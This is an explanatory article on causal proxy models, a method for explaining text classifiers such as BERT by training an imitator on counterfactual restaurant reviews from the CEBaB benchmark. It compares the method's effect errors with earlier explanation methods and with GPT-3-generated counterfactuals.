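# Causal Proxy Models: explaining a text classifier with a trained imitator

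## The problem: what would the model have said if one thing in the text were different?

A causal proxy model is a neural network that explains another network, a text classifier, by imitating it. The classifier takes in a text and outputs a probability for each of several categories, such as one to five stars for a restaurant review. The proxy starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to reproduce both what the classifier outputs on a text and what it would output if one property of that text were different, for instance if the review described a friendly waiter instead of a rude one.

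*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* introduced the method in a September 2022 preprint and was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2023. Zhengxuan Wu, Karel D'Oosterlinck, Atticus Geiger, Amir Zur and Christopher Potts wrote it while at Stanford University, and D'Oosterlinck was also at Ghent University. Geiger, then a doctoral student, later became principal investigator of the Pr(Ai)²R Group, a non-profit that studies how to interpret AI models.

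The properties in question are concepts, which are features of a text that a person can name, such as a reviewer's opinion of the food. Many other explanation methods score single words or neurons. But someone who screens job applications with a classifier may want to know whether an applicant's gender affected the score, and a list of influential words shows that only indirectly. Below, N is the classifier being explained, which Wu and colleagues call the black-box model, and P is its proxy. N's weights never change.

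### Why an open network still poses a causal question

N is called a black box, but its owner can read every weight, and the same text always gives the same output. Changing one thing in the text and running N again would seem enough to find out what N would have said.

Suppose a diner writes a review after being served by a rude waiter. The question is what N would output on the review the same diner would have written about the same evening if the waiter had been friendly. The difficulty is that this second review does not exist. If it did, running N on it once would answer the question.

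Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and Wu and colleagues take their version from Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* illustrates it with a patient, Joyce, who gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. She would have died after one year with a new surgery, but nobody will ever observe that outcome. With a classifier, only the changed input is missing, because running the classifier on it would give the outcome.

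So there are two causal systems to distinguish. Anyone can trace the computation inside N, but nobody can trace the process in the world that produced the text. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, makes a similar distinction. He counts tracing a network's internal mechanisms as successful causal discovery, but classes why a model made a particular decision as a counterfactual question, and argues that answering it requires a causal model of how the data arise. His proof depends on defining an answer as correct only if it agrees with the true causal model, but his classification still fits the example of the rude waiter well.

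Existing reviews alone are not enough to isolate the effect of service on N's output. Restaurants with good service may well have good food too, so the difference between N's average output on reviews that praise the service and on reviews that complain about it may include some of the effect of the food.

### A causal story behind a review

To define the missing text exactly, Wu and colleagues assume a simple account of how people write reviews. A dining experience, U, sets the value of each concept. The concepts and the circumstances of the writing, V, together produce the text. The experience affects the text only through the concepts, so anything else that shapes the wording, such as the writer's mood or habits of phrase, must be part of V.

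The counterfactual text is what this process would produce if one concept took a new value and everything else, including the experience and the writing circumstances, stayed the same. In principle, one could compute it in the three steps Karimi lists: infer the background conditions from what was observed (abduction), change the one variable (action), and run the process again (prediction). With reviews, the first step fails because nobody can recover a diner's state of mind from two sentences about lobster. The function that turns a state of mind and four verdicts into prose is also unknown.

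The story is also simplified, because changing the verdict on noise leaves the verdict on ambiance unchanged. In a real restaurant, a deafening room would probably make both verdicts worse.

The true counterfactual text can't be obtained, so Wu and colleagues use approximate counterfactuals, which are real texts that stand in for it. They get these texts in two ways.

- **Human-written.** A crowdworker edits the original review so that it expresses the new value of the concept, and tries to leave the rest alone. This takes more judgement than swapping a word. Putting "friendly" for "rude" in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" leaves a "but" that no longer makes sense, so the editor has to change that as well.
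- **Sampled.** Someone searches the existing reviews for one that has the required value on the target concept and matches the original on all the others. For the lobster review with a friendly waiter, that means any review that praises food, ambiance and service and does not mention noise.

An edited review keeps much of the original writer's voice, but it costs money to produce. A sampled review costs almost nothing once the concept labels exist, but a different person wrote it about a different meal, so the circumstances of writing differ along with the concept. Either kind can be used to train a proxy, which learns about the change from an extra token in its input or from a swap of its hidden values.

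### CEBaB, a benchmark with the missing texts filled in

Testing explanations of this sort requires many approximate counterfactuals. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark of them, *CEBaB*, from restaurant reviews. Four of the five people behind causal proxy models, all but Zur, were among CEBaB's eight authors.

The dataset began with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers, paid 25 US cents per edit, rewrote each review with a goal such as "make the verdict on the food negative" or "hide the verdict on the service", which brought the total to 15,089 texts. The goals covered four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Five workers then labelled each concept in a text as positive, negative or unknown (no verdict expressed). Five workers also rated each whole text from 1 to 5 stars.

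Abraham and colleagues illustrate the structure with invented miniatures, shorter than the real reviews:

| Goal of the edit | Text | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| (original) | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | 4 |
| Food negative | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 2 |
| Service positive | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 5 |
| Service unknown | Excellent lobster and decor. | 5 |
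| Noise negative | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter, and noisy. | 3 |

In 99% of the edits, at least three of the five labellers chose the label the editor was aiming for. There are 1,291 pairs of texts that differ only in whether they include a positive verdict on the food, but only 260 such pairs for noise, since many diners never mention it.

Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, to predict the reviews' star ratings. When an edit changes a review's description of the food from negative to positive, the human rating rises by 1.84 stars on average and BERT's prediction rises by 1.90. For service, the increases are 0.98 and 1.42. Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of numbers well aligned, and the order of the concepts is the same in both, but for service the classifier's rating rises almost half a star more than the human rating. An explanation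 of the classifier N has to predict the 1.42, whether or not service should matter that much.

To keep the test fair, all edits of one review stay together in either the training data or the test data. The classifiers to be explained are also trained on a reduced set of 1,755 texts, with only one text from each family of edits, so that they cannot learn a concept's effect by comparing an original with its edits.

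*CEBaB* is still a narrow benchmark. Its datasheet endorses only two uses, scientific experiments on sentiment analysis and the assessment of causal explanation methods, and notes that no effort was made to cover cuisines or US regions evenly.

### Measuring an effect, and the error of an explanation

With an original text x and its human-written edit x′, the concept effect is a subtraction:

concept effect = N(x′) − N(x)

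N outputs one probability per star rating, so the effect is a list of five numbers, which add up to zero because whatever probability one rating gains, the others lose. The papers call this effect the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE. In the formal definition of Abraham and colleagues, the first term is N's average output over all the texts that the same dining experience could have produced with the concept changed. The measured version replaces that average with N's output on a single human-edited text.

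An explanation method has to predict the effect without the edit. It gets the original text and a description of the change, such as "service becomes positive", and returns five numbers of its own. The effect error is the distance between the predicted numbers and the measured ones, averaged over all the pairs in the test set. Lower is better. Abraham and colleagues compute it with three distances:

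- **L2** is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists. It depends on both the direction and the size of the effect.
- **Cosine** is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It depends on direction only: 0 means the same direction, 1 a right angle and 2 the opposite direction.
- **NormDiff** is the difference between the lengths of the two lists, with the sign dropped. It depends on size only.

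The lobster review shows how they work, using probabilities made up for illustration. An editor has turned the rude waiter into a friendly one, and an explanation method has tried to predict how this affects N's output.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N on the original | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| N on the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Concept effect | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
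| Predicted effect | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

The prediction is off by 0.1 in two places, so the L2 error is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.141. The cosine error is only 0.031 because the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The measured effect has length √0.22 = 0.469 and the predicted one √0.14 = 0.374, which gives a NormDiff of 0.095. The method predicts the kind of change a friendly waiter makes but somewhat underestimates its size.

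Cosine and NormDiff errors can each be 0 for a bad explanation. If the method had predicted exactly twice the true effect, its cosine error would be 0 and its L2 error 0.469. If it had got the size right but every sign wrong, so that a friendly waiter lowered the restaurant's rating, its NormDiff would be 0 and its cosine error would be 2, the maximum. L2 is above 0 in both cases but doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes, which is a reason to report all three metrics.

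Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) still score explanations in *LIBERTy* by the same effect and three distances, although they regard human-written edits as an imperfect proxy for the true counterfactual.

### Most methods of 2022 did not beat a simple match

Abraham and colleagues used the benchmark to compare six explanation methods with a deliberately simple baseline. The baseline finds another review with the labels the counterfactual text should have, runs N on it, and subtracts N's output on the original. It uses this sampled counterfactual directly and requires no training beyond the classifier that predicts the concept labels. The errors below are for BERT as a five-star classifier.

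| Method | How it estimates the effect | L2 | Cosine | NormDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching baseline | Runs N on another review with the required labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple regression from concept labels to N's output | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | Removes the concept from the hidden values by linear projection | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | Subtracts N's average output on reviews with the old label from that on reviews with the new one | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
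| CausaLM | Trains a second model whose hidden values lack the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Measures N's sensitivity along a hidden direction that stands for the concept | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides the prediction among the concepts by a rule from game theory | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | Subtracts one random set of probabilities from another | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

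The baseline leads most clearly on the size of effects. INLP ties with it on direction, and the S-Learner does better on L2, as it did for all four network architectures in the five-star task. TCAV and ConceptSHAP did no better than random guessing on direction.

Part of the gap arises because the baseline and the S-Learner use the direction of the change and predicted labels for all four concepts, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM use neither. CausaLM and INLP can also only estimate what happens when a concept is removed from a text, so they can't estimate the effect of changing a waiter from rude to friendly. The result is therefore more useful as a warning against relying on these methods as they stood than as a ranking of the ideas behind them.

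Abraham and colleagues did not use the human-edited reviews in the training data for any of the six methods, but they hoped later methods would.

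## How a proxy is trained: a token in the input or a swap of hidden states

Wu and colleagues trained the proxy on pairs, each made up of a text and an approximate counterfactual whose labels differ from the text's on one concept. The human-written edits in CEBaB's training set give 19,684 pairs. Sampling other reviews as counterfactuals gives 74,574 pairs from only 1,755 reviews, because one review can serve as the counterfactual for many others. Each pair is used in both directions, so from the lobster review with the rude waiter and its edit with the friendly one, the proxy can learn what happens when service improves and when it gets worse.

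The sampled data also include pairs of identical texts. In these pairs, the "change" sets a concept to the value it already has, such as setting service to bad in a review that already complains about the waiter, so the proxy's output should stay the same.

### Both variants start as a copy of N

P has the same architecture as N and starts with N's weights, so before training the two networks give the same output on every text. Training then changes P's weights to teach it about counterfactuals, which could spoil the match on actual texts. The first loss penalises that:

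mimic loss = CE(N(x), P(x))

CE stands for cross-entropy. For each star rating, it multiplies N's probability by the negative logarithm of P's probability, then adds up the five results. For a given output of N, the sum is lowest when P's probabilities equal N's.

Wu and colleagues use a smoothed version, which flattens the probabilities by dividing both networks' raw scores by a "temperature" of 2 before converting them. In the made-up example above, N gave the lobster review a probability of 0.5 for four stars and 0.1 for two stars, which smoothing would change to 0.37 and 0.16. The less likely ratings then have more influence on training, which should help here because a concept effect consists of shifts in all five probabilities.

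This loss and the counterfactual losses below use N's output as the target rather than human star ratings. So if N gives too much weight to friendly waiters, as BERT seems to, P should learn to do the same.

### The input-based proxy: one token for each change

The simpler variant writes the concept change into P's input. Each possible change, such as "service becomes positive", gets its own new token, and with four concepts and three values there are twelve of them. A token starts out as a random list of numbers and acquires its meaning during training. P reads the original text x with the token added at the end, while N reads the approximate counterfactual x′. The loss compares their outputs:

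token loss = CE(N(x′), P(x + token))

For the lobster review, P's input is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" followed by the token for positive service. N's input is "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". P has to produce N's output for the second text using only the first text and the token. The total loss is the mimic loss plus three times the token loss.

Once P is trained, nobody has to write an edit. To explain N's output on a new review, one adds the token, runs P and subtracts N's output on the original:

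predicted effect = P(x + token) − N(x)

Suppose P outputs 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for the lobster review with the token. Subtracting N's output on the original review gives 0, 0, −0.1, −0.2 and +0.3, which is the predicted effect from the earlier example.

Because P reads the review as well as the token, it can predict a large effect for one text and a small one for another, whereas CONEXP, which subtracts average outputs, predicts the same effect of better service for every review. But this training doesn't determine where inside P the information about service ends up, because the token can influence every layer. Training the hidden-state proxy does determine the location, using a technique from earlier work by some of the same people.

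### Interchange interventions, and how to train with them

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe an interchange intervention that uses two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records some of its hidden values. The network then processes the base, but with the recorded values in place of its own, so the rest of the network works with a mixture of the two inputs.

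A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The network might add the first two, then add the third to their sum. Given 1, 3 and 5, this procedure produces an intermediate sum of 4 and a total of 9. Given 4, 5 and 6, it produces an intermediate sum of 9 and a total of 15. If the 9 from the second calculation replaces the 4 in the first, the total becomes 9 + 5 = 14.

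The experimenter can now do the same to the network. If a hidden neuron holds the intermediate sum, copying its value from the run on 4, 5 and 6 into the run on 1, 3 and 5 should make the network output 14 as well. One success is some evidence that the neuron holds the sum. If the network and the procedure agree for all pairs of inputs, the neuron plays the same causal role in the network as the intermediate sum does in the procedure.

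Interchange intervention training (IIT) turns this test into a training objective. The loss compares the network's output after the swap with 14, the answer from the simple procedure, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Because the network computed the swapped value from the source, the correction flows back through both runs. The weights before the swap get two updates, one for how they processed the base and one for how they processed the source.

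Correct answers on ordinary inputs do not guarantee this kind of structure. Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that computes logical AND, with one hidden value assigned to each of its two inputs. It gets all four possible inputs right but 6 of the 32 possible swaps wrong. In one of the six failures, the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and the experimenter copies the first hidden value. Both hidden values should now stand for "true", but each also depends slightly on the other input, and together they come to 0.95, just short of the 1 the network needs to output "true". One training step on a single swap fixed all six failures.

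Geiger and colleagues also prove that if the IIT loss is zero, the network and the simple procedure respond the same way to every swap. They don't expect real training to reach zero, so they measure how often the two agree.

### The hidden-state proxy: three texts in each training step

For the addition network, the simple procedure gives the right answer after a swap. No such procedure exists for how N rates a restaurant review, so Wu and colleagues use N's output on the approximate counterfactual. A training step therefore involves three texts. The source in this example is invented.

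| Role | Text | Read by |
|---|---|---|
| Original (x) | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | P |
| Approximate counterfactual (x′) | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | N |
| Source (s) | Lovely waiter, but bland soup, a shabby room and terrible noise. | P |

The source only has to have the required value of the target concept, which here is positive service. It can be about any meal at any restaurant. P processes the source first, and the values at its intervention site for service then replace those in its run on the original. The loss compares the result with N's output on the edit:

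swap loss = CE(N(x′), P(x, with the service site taken from s))

In BERT, the site for each concept is a block of 192 values in the tenth of the network's twelve layers. The blocks are parts of the vector for the marker token that BERT puts at the start of every text. This vector has 768 values, so the four blocks for food, service, ambiance and noise fill it exactly.

When P runs on the original, its input describes a rude waiter and contains no token to indicate otherwise. Only the 192 swapped values indicate that service should now be good. The loss can therefore fall only if P stores the praise for the waiter in the service block when it runs on the source, and if the rest of P relies on that block for its information about service. If the later layers picked up "rude waiter" from elsewhere, the predicted rating would stay too low.

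If the bland soup also affected the service block, the swap would lower the predicted rating of a review that praises the lobster. N's output on the edit has no such drop, so the loss would rise. Training therefore pushes information about service into the block and information about the other concepts out of it.

This second pressure is strongest when the source differs from the original on all the other concepts, as it does here. Wu and colleagues describe that as the ideal case but do not require it when they sample sources. The architecture also lets information bypass the swap. The vectors for the words "rude" and "waiter" remain in BERT's tenth layer afterward, and the last two layers can still use them, although training discourages this.

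Wu and colleagues add an auxiliary loss, following the advice of the IIT paper. A small classifier reads the block for each concept and predicts that concept's label, and its errors train both the classifier and P:

label loss = the sum, over the four concepts, of CE(label, prediction from that concept's block)

The total loss is the mimic loss plus the label loss plus three times the swap loss.

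To use the finished proxy on a new review, one picks any training review with the required label, such as one that praises the service. P processes it, and its service block goes into P's run on the new review. As before, the last step is to subtract N's output:

predicted effect = P(x, with the service site taken from s) − N(x)

For the lobster review, any review that describes a friendly waiter can serve as the source. The prediction can vary somewhat with the source chosen, which doesn't happen with the input-based proxy.

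### Where to put the site, and when to stop

Besides BERT, Wu and colleagues trained proxies for RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT; GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator; and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. For BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, they tried the site in every second layer and gave each concept between 1 and 192 values. Later layers generally worked better, and so did larger blocks of values, although the gains shrank as the blocks grew. The best layer was the tenth for BERT, the eighth for RoBERTa and the twelfth and last for GPT-2. Wu and colleagues suggest that BERT and RoBERTa benefit from having a few layers left to process the new values.

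The paper measured these trials on the test set and then used the best settings in its other experiments, so the reported errors of the hidden-state proxy are probably a little too low. This doesn't affect the input-based proxy, which has no site to choose.

Wu and colleagues also use the benchmark to decide when to stop training. They stop when the cosine error no longer improves on a development set, which is separate from the training and test data. The pairs in that set are human-written edits, so even a proxy trained on sampled pairs needs some human-written ones. In the BERT run they plot, the L2 and NormDiff errors were still falling when the cosine error reached its minimum. Longer training might therefore have improved the predicted sizes of effects but made their predicted directions less accurate.

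### What happens when parts of the method are missing

Wu and colleagues tested the hidden-state proxy with parts of it removed or replaced. These are the effect errors for BERT with human-written counterfactuals, averaged over three training runs:

| Version | L2 | Cosine | NormDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| No label loss | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| No swap loss | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
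| N itself as the proxy, with no further training | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| A network with random weights | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Full method, source picked at random | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Full method, source picked by predicted label | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Most of the reduction in error comes from the swap loss. Without it, the L2 error is almost as high as when N itself serves as the proxy, so N's ordinary training evidently did not gather the information about each concept in the chosen block. N's own L2 and NormDiff errors are also close to each other, as expected if the swap hardly changed the output, because a predicted effect of zero makes both errors equal to the size of the true effect.

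The label loss helps much less. Removing it raises the L2 error by 0.02 for each of the four architectures. For BERT, that is no more than the variation between training runs, but the increase is probably real because it appears in all four.

The network with random weights has a lower cosine error than the version without the swap loss, even though its weights encode nothing about restaurants. This is probably because it gives nearly the same output on every text. Subtracting N's output on a glowing review from that output gives a predicted drop in rating, and most edits to a glowing review do lower the rating. A moderate cosine error is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anything about a concept.

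The last two rows change only how the trained proxy is used. When the source is picked at random, the service block often contains the wrong verdict on service, and the L2 error rises from 0.45 to 0.70. This is good evidence that the output depends on what the source says about the concept. Picking the source by the auxiliary classifier's predicted label works as well as picking it by the human label, so sources for a trained proxy could probably come from unlabelled reviews.

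### How this differs from probes and concept bottlenecks

The auxiliary classifier resembles a probe, a small model trained to read some property from the hidden values of a finished network. A probe might find the verdict on service in N's tenth layer, but N might not use that information when it predicts the stars. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that reading a property successfully with any kind of probe does not guarantee that the property plays a causal role.

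Without the swap loss, the label loss still rewarded P for making each concept readable from its block, but swapping the blocks predicted N's behaviour badly. The swap loss adds the requirement that a change in the block must change the output in the right way.

Concept bottleneck models instead predict a value for each concept and then compute the final answer from those values alone. A user can change the value for service from negative to positive by hand and see how this affects the rating. The S-Learner from the benchmark comparison works in much the same way.

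Such a model is easy to read, but it loses detail. Four concepts with three values each allow only 81 combinations, and any two reviews with the same combination get the same rating, even if one calls the lobster "good" and the other calls it "the best I have ever eaten". If N responds to that difference, a model that uses only the labels can't imitate N's response.

The hidden-state proxy keeps 192 numbers for each concept, and the rest of the text can still influence the output through other parts of the network. It can therefore reproduce more of N's behaviour. But its blocks have no labelled settings, so a user who wants to make the service positive has to find a review that praises a waiter and copy the service block from it.

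## How accurately the proxies predict the model's behaviour

Wu and colleagues trained proxies for the four classifiers released with CEBaB: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the LSTM. All four predict a review's rating, from one to five stars. The effect errors below are averages over the 3,958 pairs of reviews in the test set.

### What the proxies had to beat

Wu and colleagues compared the proxies with a composite of earlier results. For each classifier and each distance, they took the lowest error that any method in the original CEBaB comparison had reached. For BERT, the L2 error of 0.74 comes from the S-Learner, the cosine error of 0.59 from INLP and the NormDiff error of 0.44 from the matching baseline. No single method had achieved all three, so the composite is harder to beat than any one method.

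None of those methods had trained on human-edited texts. To make the comparison fairer, Wu and colleagues also added these texts to the training set of the S-Learner, the regression that predicts N's output from concept labels.

They also added a method that writes the missing text. GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, received the original review, a few example pairs and an instruction such as to include positive mentions of service. N then ran on the new version:

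predicted effect = N(GPT-3's text) − N(x)

This needs no training, but GPT-3 has to generate a new text for every explanation.

### Lower errors than any earlier method

The table gives the preprint's figures, averaged over three training runs. Each cell lists the L2, cosine and NormDiff errors in that order.

| Method | Counterfactuals used | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
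| Best earlier scores | none | 0.74 / 0.59 / 0.44 | 0.78 / 0.58 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.59 / 0.40 | 0.73 / 0.64 / 0.50 |
| S-Learner | sampled | 0.74 / 0.63 / 0.53 | 0.78 / 0.65 / 0.58 | 0.61 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.73 / 0.64 / 0.53 |
| GPT-3 | sampled | 0.71 / 0.51 / 0.35 | 0.74 / 0.53 / 0.36 | 0.65 / 0.52 / 0.34 | 0.76 / 0.57 / 0.41 |
| Input-based proxy | sampled | 0.63 / 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.66 / 0.46 / 0.42 | 0.55 / 0.47 / 0.32 | 0.66 / 0.50 / 0.42 |
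| Hidden-state proxy | sampled | 0.60 / 0.45 / 0.38 | 0.67 / 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.30 | 0.64 / 0.50 / 0.41 |
| S-Learner | human-written | 0.73 / 0.60 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.59 / 0.40 | 0.72 / 0.63 / 0.54 |
| GPT-3 | human-written | 0.45 / 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.48 / 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.43 / 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.49 / 0.44 / 0.30 |
| Input-based proxy | human-written | 0.45 / 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.38 / 0.26 | 0.41 / 0.37 / 0.23 | 0.52 / 0.45 / 0.34 |
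| Hidden-state proxy | human-written | 0.45 / 0.36 / 0.27 | 0.47 / 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.41 / 0.39 / 0.27 | 0.54 / 0.46 / 0.36 |

The input-based proxy beats the earlier best in all 24 comparisons. The hidden-state proxy beats it in 23 and ties in the other, on the size of effects for RoBERTa with sampled counterfactuals. Wu and colleagues are therefore nearly right that both proxies beat the earlier best in every setting by a large margin.

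The proxies' errors are still large in absolute terms. In the ablation study, the untrained copy of BERT predicted almost no change and had an L2 error of 0.80, so the average true effect must have a length of roughly 0.8. The earlier best error of 0.74 was only slightly better than always predicting no change. The proxies' error of 0.45 is much lower, but it is still more than half the length of a typical effect. Their cosine error of 0.35 corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees between the predicted and true effects, compared with 66 degrees for the earlier best.

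Neither variant is clearly more accurate. The hidden-state proxy has the lower L2 error for three of the four classifiers with sampled counterfactuals, and for none of them with human-written ones. Most of the differences are between 0.01 and 0.03, about as large as the variation between training runs.

### Is it the objective or the data?

The S-Learner barely improves when given the proxies' training data. Its L2 error for BERT is 0.74 without counterfactuals, 0.74 with sampled ones and 0.73 with human-written ones. Wu and colleagues infer that the proxies' gains most likely come from the explicit counterfactual objective and not primarily from the additional data.

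The S-Learner reduces each review to one of 81 combinations of labels, and 1,755 reviews may already be enough to fit a regression that simple. Its failure to improve is therefore weak evidence about whether more text would help a network the size of BERT.

The proxies subtract N's actual output on the original review, while the S-Learner subtracts its own approximation of it. Some of the proxies' lead could also come from this difference, and an S-Learner that subtracted N(x) would have been a better control.

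Another baseline in the appendix gives stronger evidence that having counterfactual pairs is not enough. For each concept change, it averages the change in N's output over all training pairs with that change, and predicts this average for every review. It uses the same pairs as the proxies and N's outputs on both texts in each pair, but its L2 error for BERT is still 0.80 with human-written pairs and 0.81 with sampled ones. The gain seems to require a network that reads the individual review and learns to predict N's output on its counterfactual.

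The kind of counterfactual data also matters a great deal. For BERT, the input-based proxy trained on sampled counterfactuals has an L2 error 0.11 below the earlier best, and training on human-written ones lowers it by another 0.18. The number of pairs can't explain this improvement, because there are almost four times as many sampled pairs as human-written ones. But the human-written pairs draw on 11,728 different texts and the sampled pairs on only 1,755, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of careful edits from the benefit of more varied text.

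Sampled pairs have a more basic weakness. Suppose a review praises the lobster with unusual enthusiasm. A human-written edit that makes the waiter friendly will normally keep that enthusiasm, so the proxy can learn that it still affects N's output after the edit. A sampled counterfactual matches the original only on its labels, and its writer may have found the food merely good. The original's wording then adds no information about N's output on the other review beyond the labels, so the best the proxy can learn from such pairs is N's average output for each combination of labels.

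### GPT-3 as an editor

GPT-3 did about as well as the proxies when its examples were human-written edits. For BERT, it tied with both proxies on L2. For the LSTM, it had lower error than both on all three distances, with an L2 error of 0.49 against 0.52 for the input-based proxy and 0.54 for the hidden-state proxy. It also predicted the size of effects better than the hidden-state proxy for all four classifiers.

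The LSTM result is probably due to the proxy having the same architecture as N. An LSTM proxy has to learn N's counterfactual behaviour with an LSTM's limited abilities, whereas with the GPT-3 approach, GPT-3 does the difficult rewriting and N only has to classify the finished text.

GPT-3's edits depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. With six human-written edits as examples, GPT-3 changed an unresponsive server to an attentive one and kept the sentences about the food and the ambiance. When the prompt contained four sampled pairs instead, it copied their pattern and wrote a different review. For example, given a diner's complaint about average food at a celebrity chef's restaurant, it wrote "The service was amazing and the food was alright." With the sampled pairs, GPT-3's L2 error for BERT rose from 0.45 to 0.71, above the proxies' 0.60 and 0.63.

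Wu and colleagues conclude that proxies tolerate poor counterfactuals better than GPT-3 does, which is true for L2 and cosine. But for BERT and RoBERTa, GPT-3 predicted the size of effects better than both proxies, even with sampled examples.

Generating roughly 4,000 reviews with GPT-3 cost about 50 dollars, or just over a cent each, while CEBaB's human edits cost 25 cents each. Wu and colleagues thought the delay and cost might rule out GPT-3 for some explanation tasks, but suggested using it to supplement human editors when collecting training data.

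### A random review already gets much of the direction right

One baseline in the appendix ignores the concept change. It takes any review from the training data, runs N on it and subtracts N's output on the original review. For BERT, its cosine error is 0.53, lower than the earlier best of 0.59. It also beats the earlier best on direction for the other three classifiers.

The likely reason is that subtracting N's output on the original is enough to get many directions roughly right, as it was for the network with random weights.

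Choosing a review with the correct labels raises the cosine error to 0.60. This may be because such a review often gets nearly the same rating as the original, so the difference between the two outputs is small and its direction depends largely on incidental differences in wording.

In the comparison by Abraham and colleagues, random guessing had a cosine error of 1.00, but that baseline never used N's output on the original review, so the random review is a better reference point. Compared with the random review's cosine error of 0.53, the input-based proxy's 0.46 with sampled counterfactuals is a modest improvement, and its 0.35 with human-written ones is a substantial one. The L2 errors are more favourable to the proxies, because the random review's L2 error is 0.84, which is worse than predicting no change.

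### Some choices relied on human edits or test scores

Even in the "sampled" rows, Wu and colleagues used 3,898 human-edited development pairs to decide when to stop training, so those scores don't show how well the method works with labelled reviews alone. Without edits, training would need another stopping rule, such as the error on held-out sampled pairs, and they don't report how well that works. The S-Learner used a standard regression with default settings and wasn't tuned on the edited pairs.

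The hidden-state proxy has a further advantage, because test scores also guided the choice of its intervention site. This can't explain the gain over earlier methods, since the input-based proxy does about equally well without that advantage. But it makes small differences between the two proxies even less informative. For example, the hidden-state proxy's 0.03 lead in L2 for BERT with sampled data could come entirely from this choice.

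### One explainer per model, or one for all

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) describes causal proxy models as effective, but calls the need to train a separate explainer for each model a major disadvantage. A company that wants to know which of ten hiring models gives the most weight to gender would need to train ten proxies. With counterfactual texts, the company could write one set and run all ten models on it, because the texts don't depend on the model.

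Gat and colleagues tested two ways to get such texts. The first is to have a language model write them, as Wu and colleagues did with GPT-3. Gat and colleagues used ChatGPT and T5, a much smaller model that they trained on CEBaB's human-written edits. The second is matching, which searches existing reviews for a suitable stand-in. They trained a network to place a review close to its ChatGPT-written counterfactuals and far from texts in which the wrong concept has changed. The method then picks the nearest real review, up to 1,000 times faster than a language model can write a counterfactual.

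They also averaged the predictions from ten texts, which lowered the L2 error of every method. These are the errors for BERT, again in the order L2, cosine and NormDiff:

| Source of the counterfactual | One text | Average over ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.42 / 0.28 / 0.23 | 0.36 / 0.23 / 0.23 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.45 / 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.42 / 0.28 / 0.24 |
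| ChatGPT without examples | 0.47 / 0.35 / 0.25 | 0.42 / 0.31 / 0.25 |
| Trained matching | 0.70 / 0.55 / 0.39 | 0.63 / 0.46 / 0.41 |
| Matching on concept labels | 0.81 / 0.58 / 0.45 | 0.68 / 0.48 / 0.43 |
| Random review | 0.96 / 0.62 / 0.49 | 0.78 / 0.51 / 0.47 |

Gat and colleagues did not run causal proxy models, so their results can be compared only roughly with the proxies' 0.45 / 0.35 / 0.24. They gave equal weight to 24 kinds of concept change, so rare changes, such as those to noise, count as much as common ones. A random review scores 0.96 on L2 in their test and 0.84 in Wu and colleagues' appendix. Their test may therefore be somewhat harder, so T5 with ten texts is probably more accurate than the proxies.

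That would be a serious problem for proxies trained on human edits. T5 needs the same expensive data, but it only has to be trained once to help explain any classifier. *MCCE* (2024), which proposes another method for estimating concept effects, uses the input-based proxy as a baseline and describes it as outperforming existing approaches on CEBaB, though that description was probably out of date by then.

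Proxies are still faster. Once trained, the input-based proxy needs one run on the review with its token, while T5 has to generate up to ten new reviews word by word before N can process them. This matters most to someone who wants millions of explanations of a single small classifier. Proxies are less attractive for a large model, because a proxy that starts as a copy of N is as large as N and requires access to N's weights. Two of the five models that Gat and colleagues explained were versions of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, whereas Wu and colleagues' largest networks had twelve layers.

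### When a causal model produces the counterfactuals

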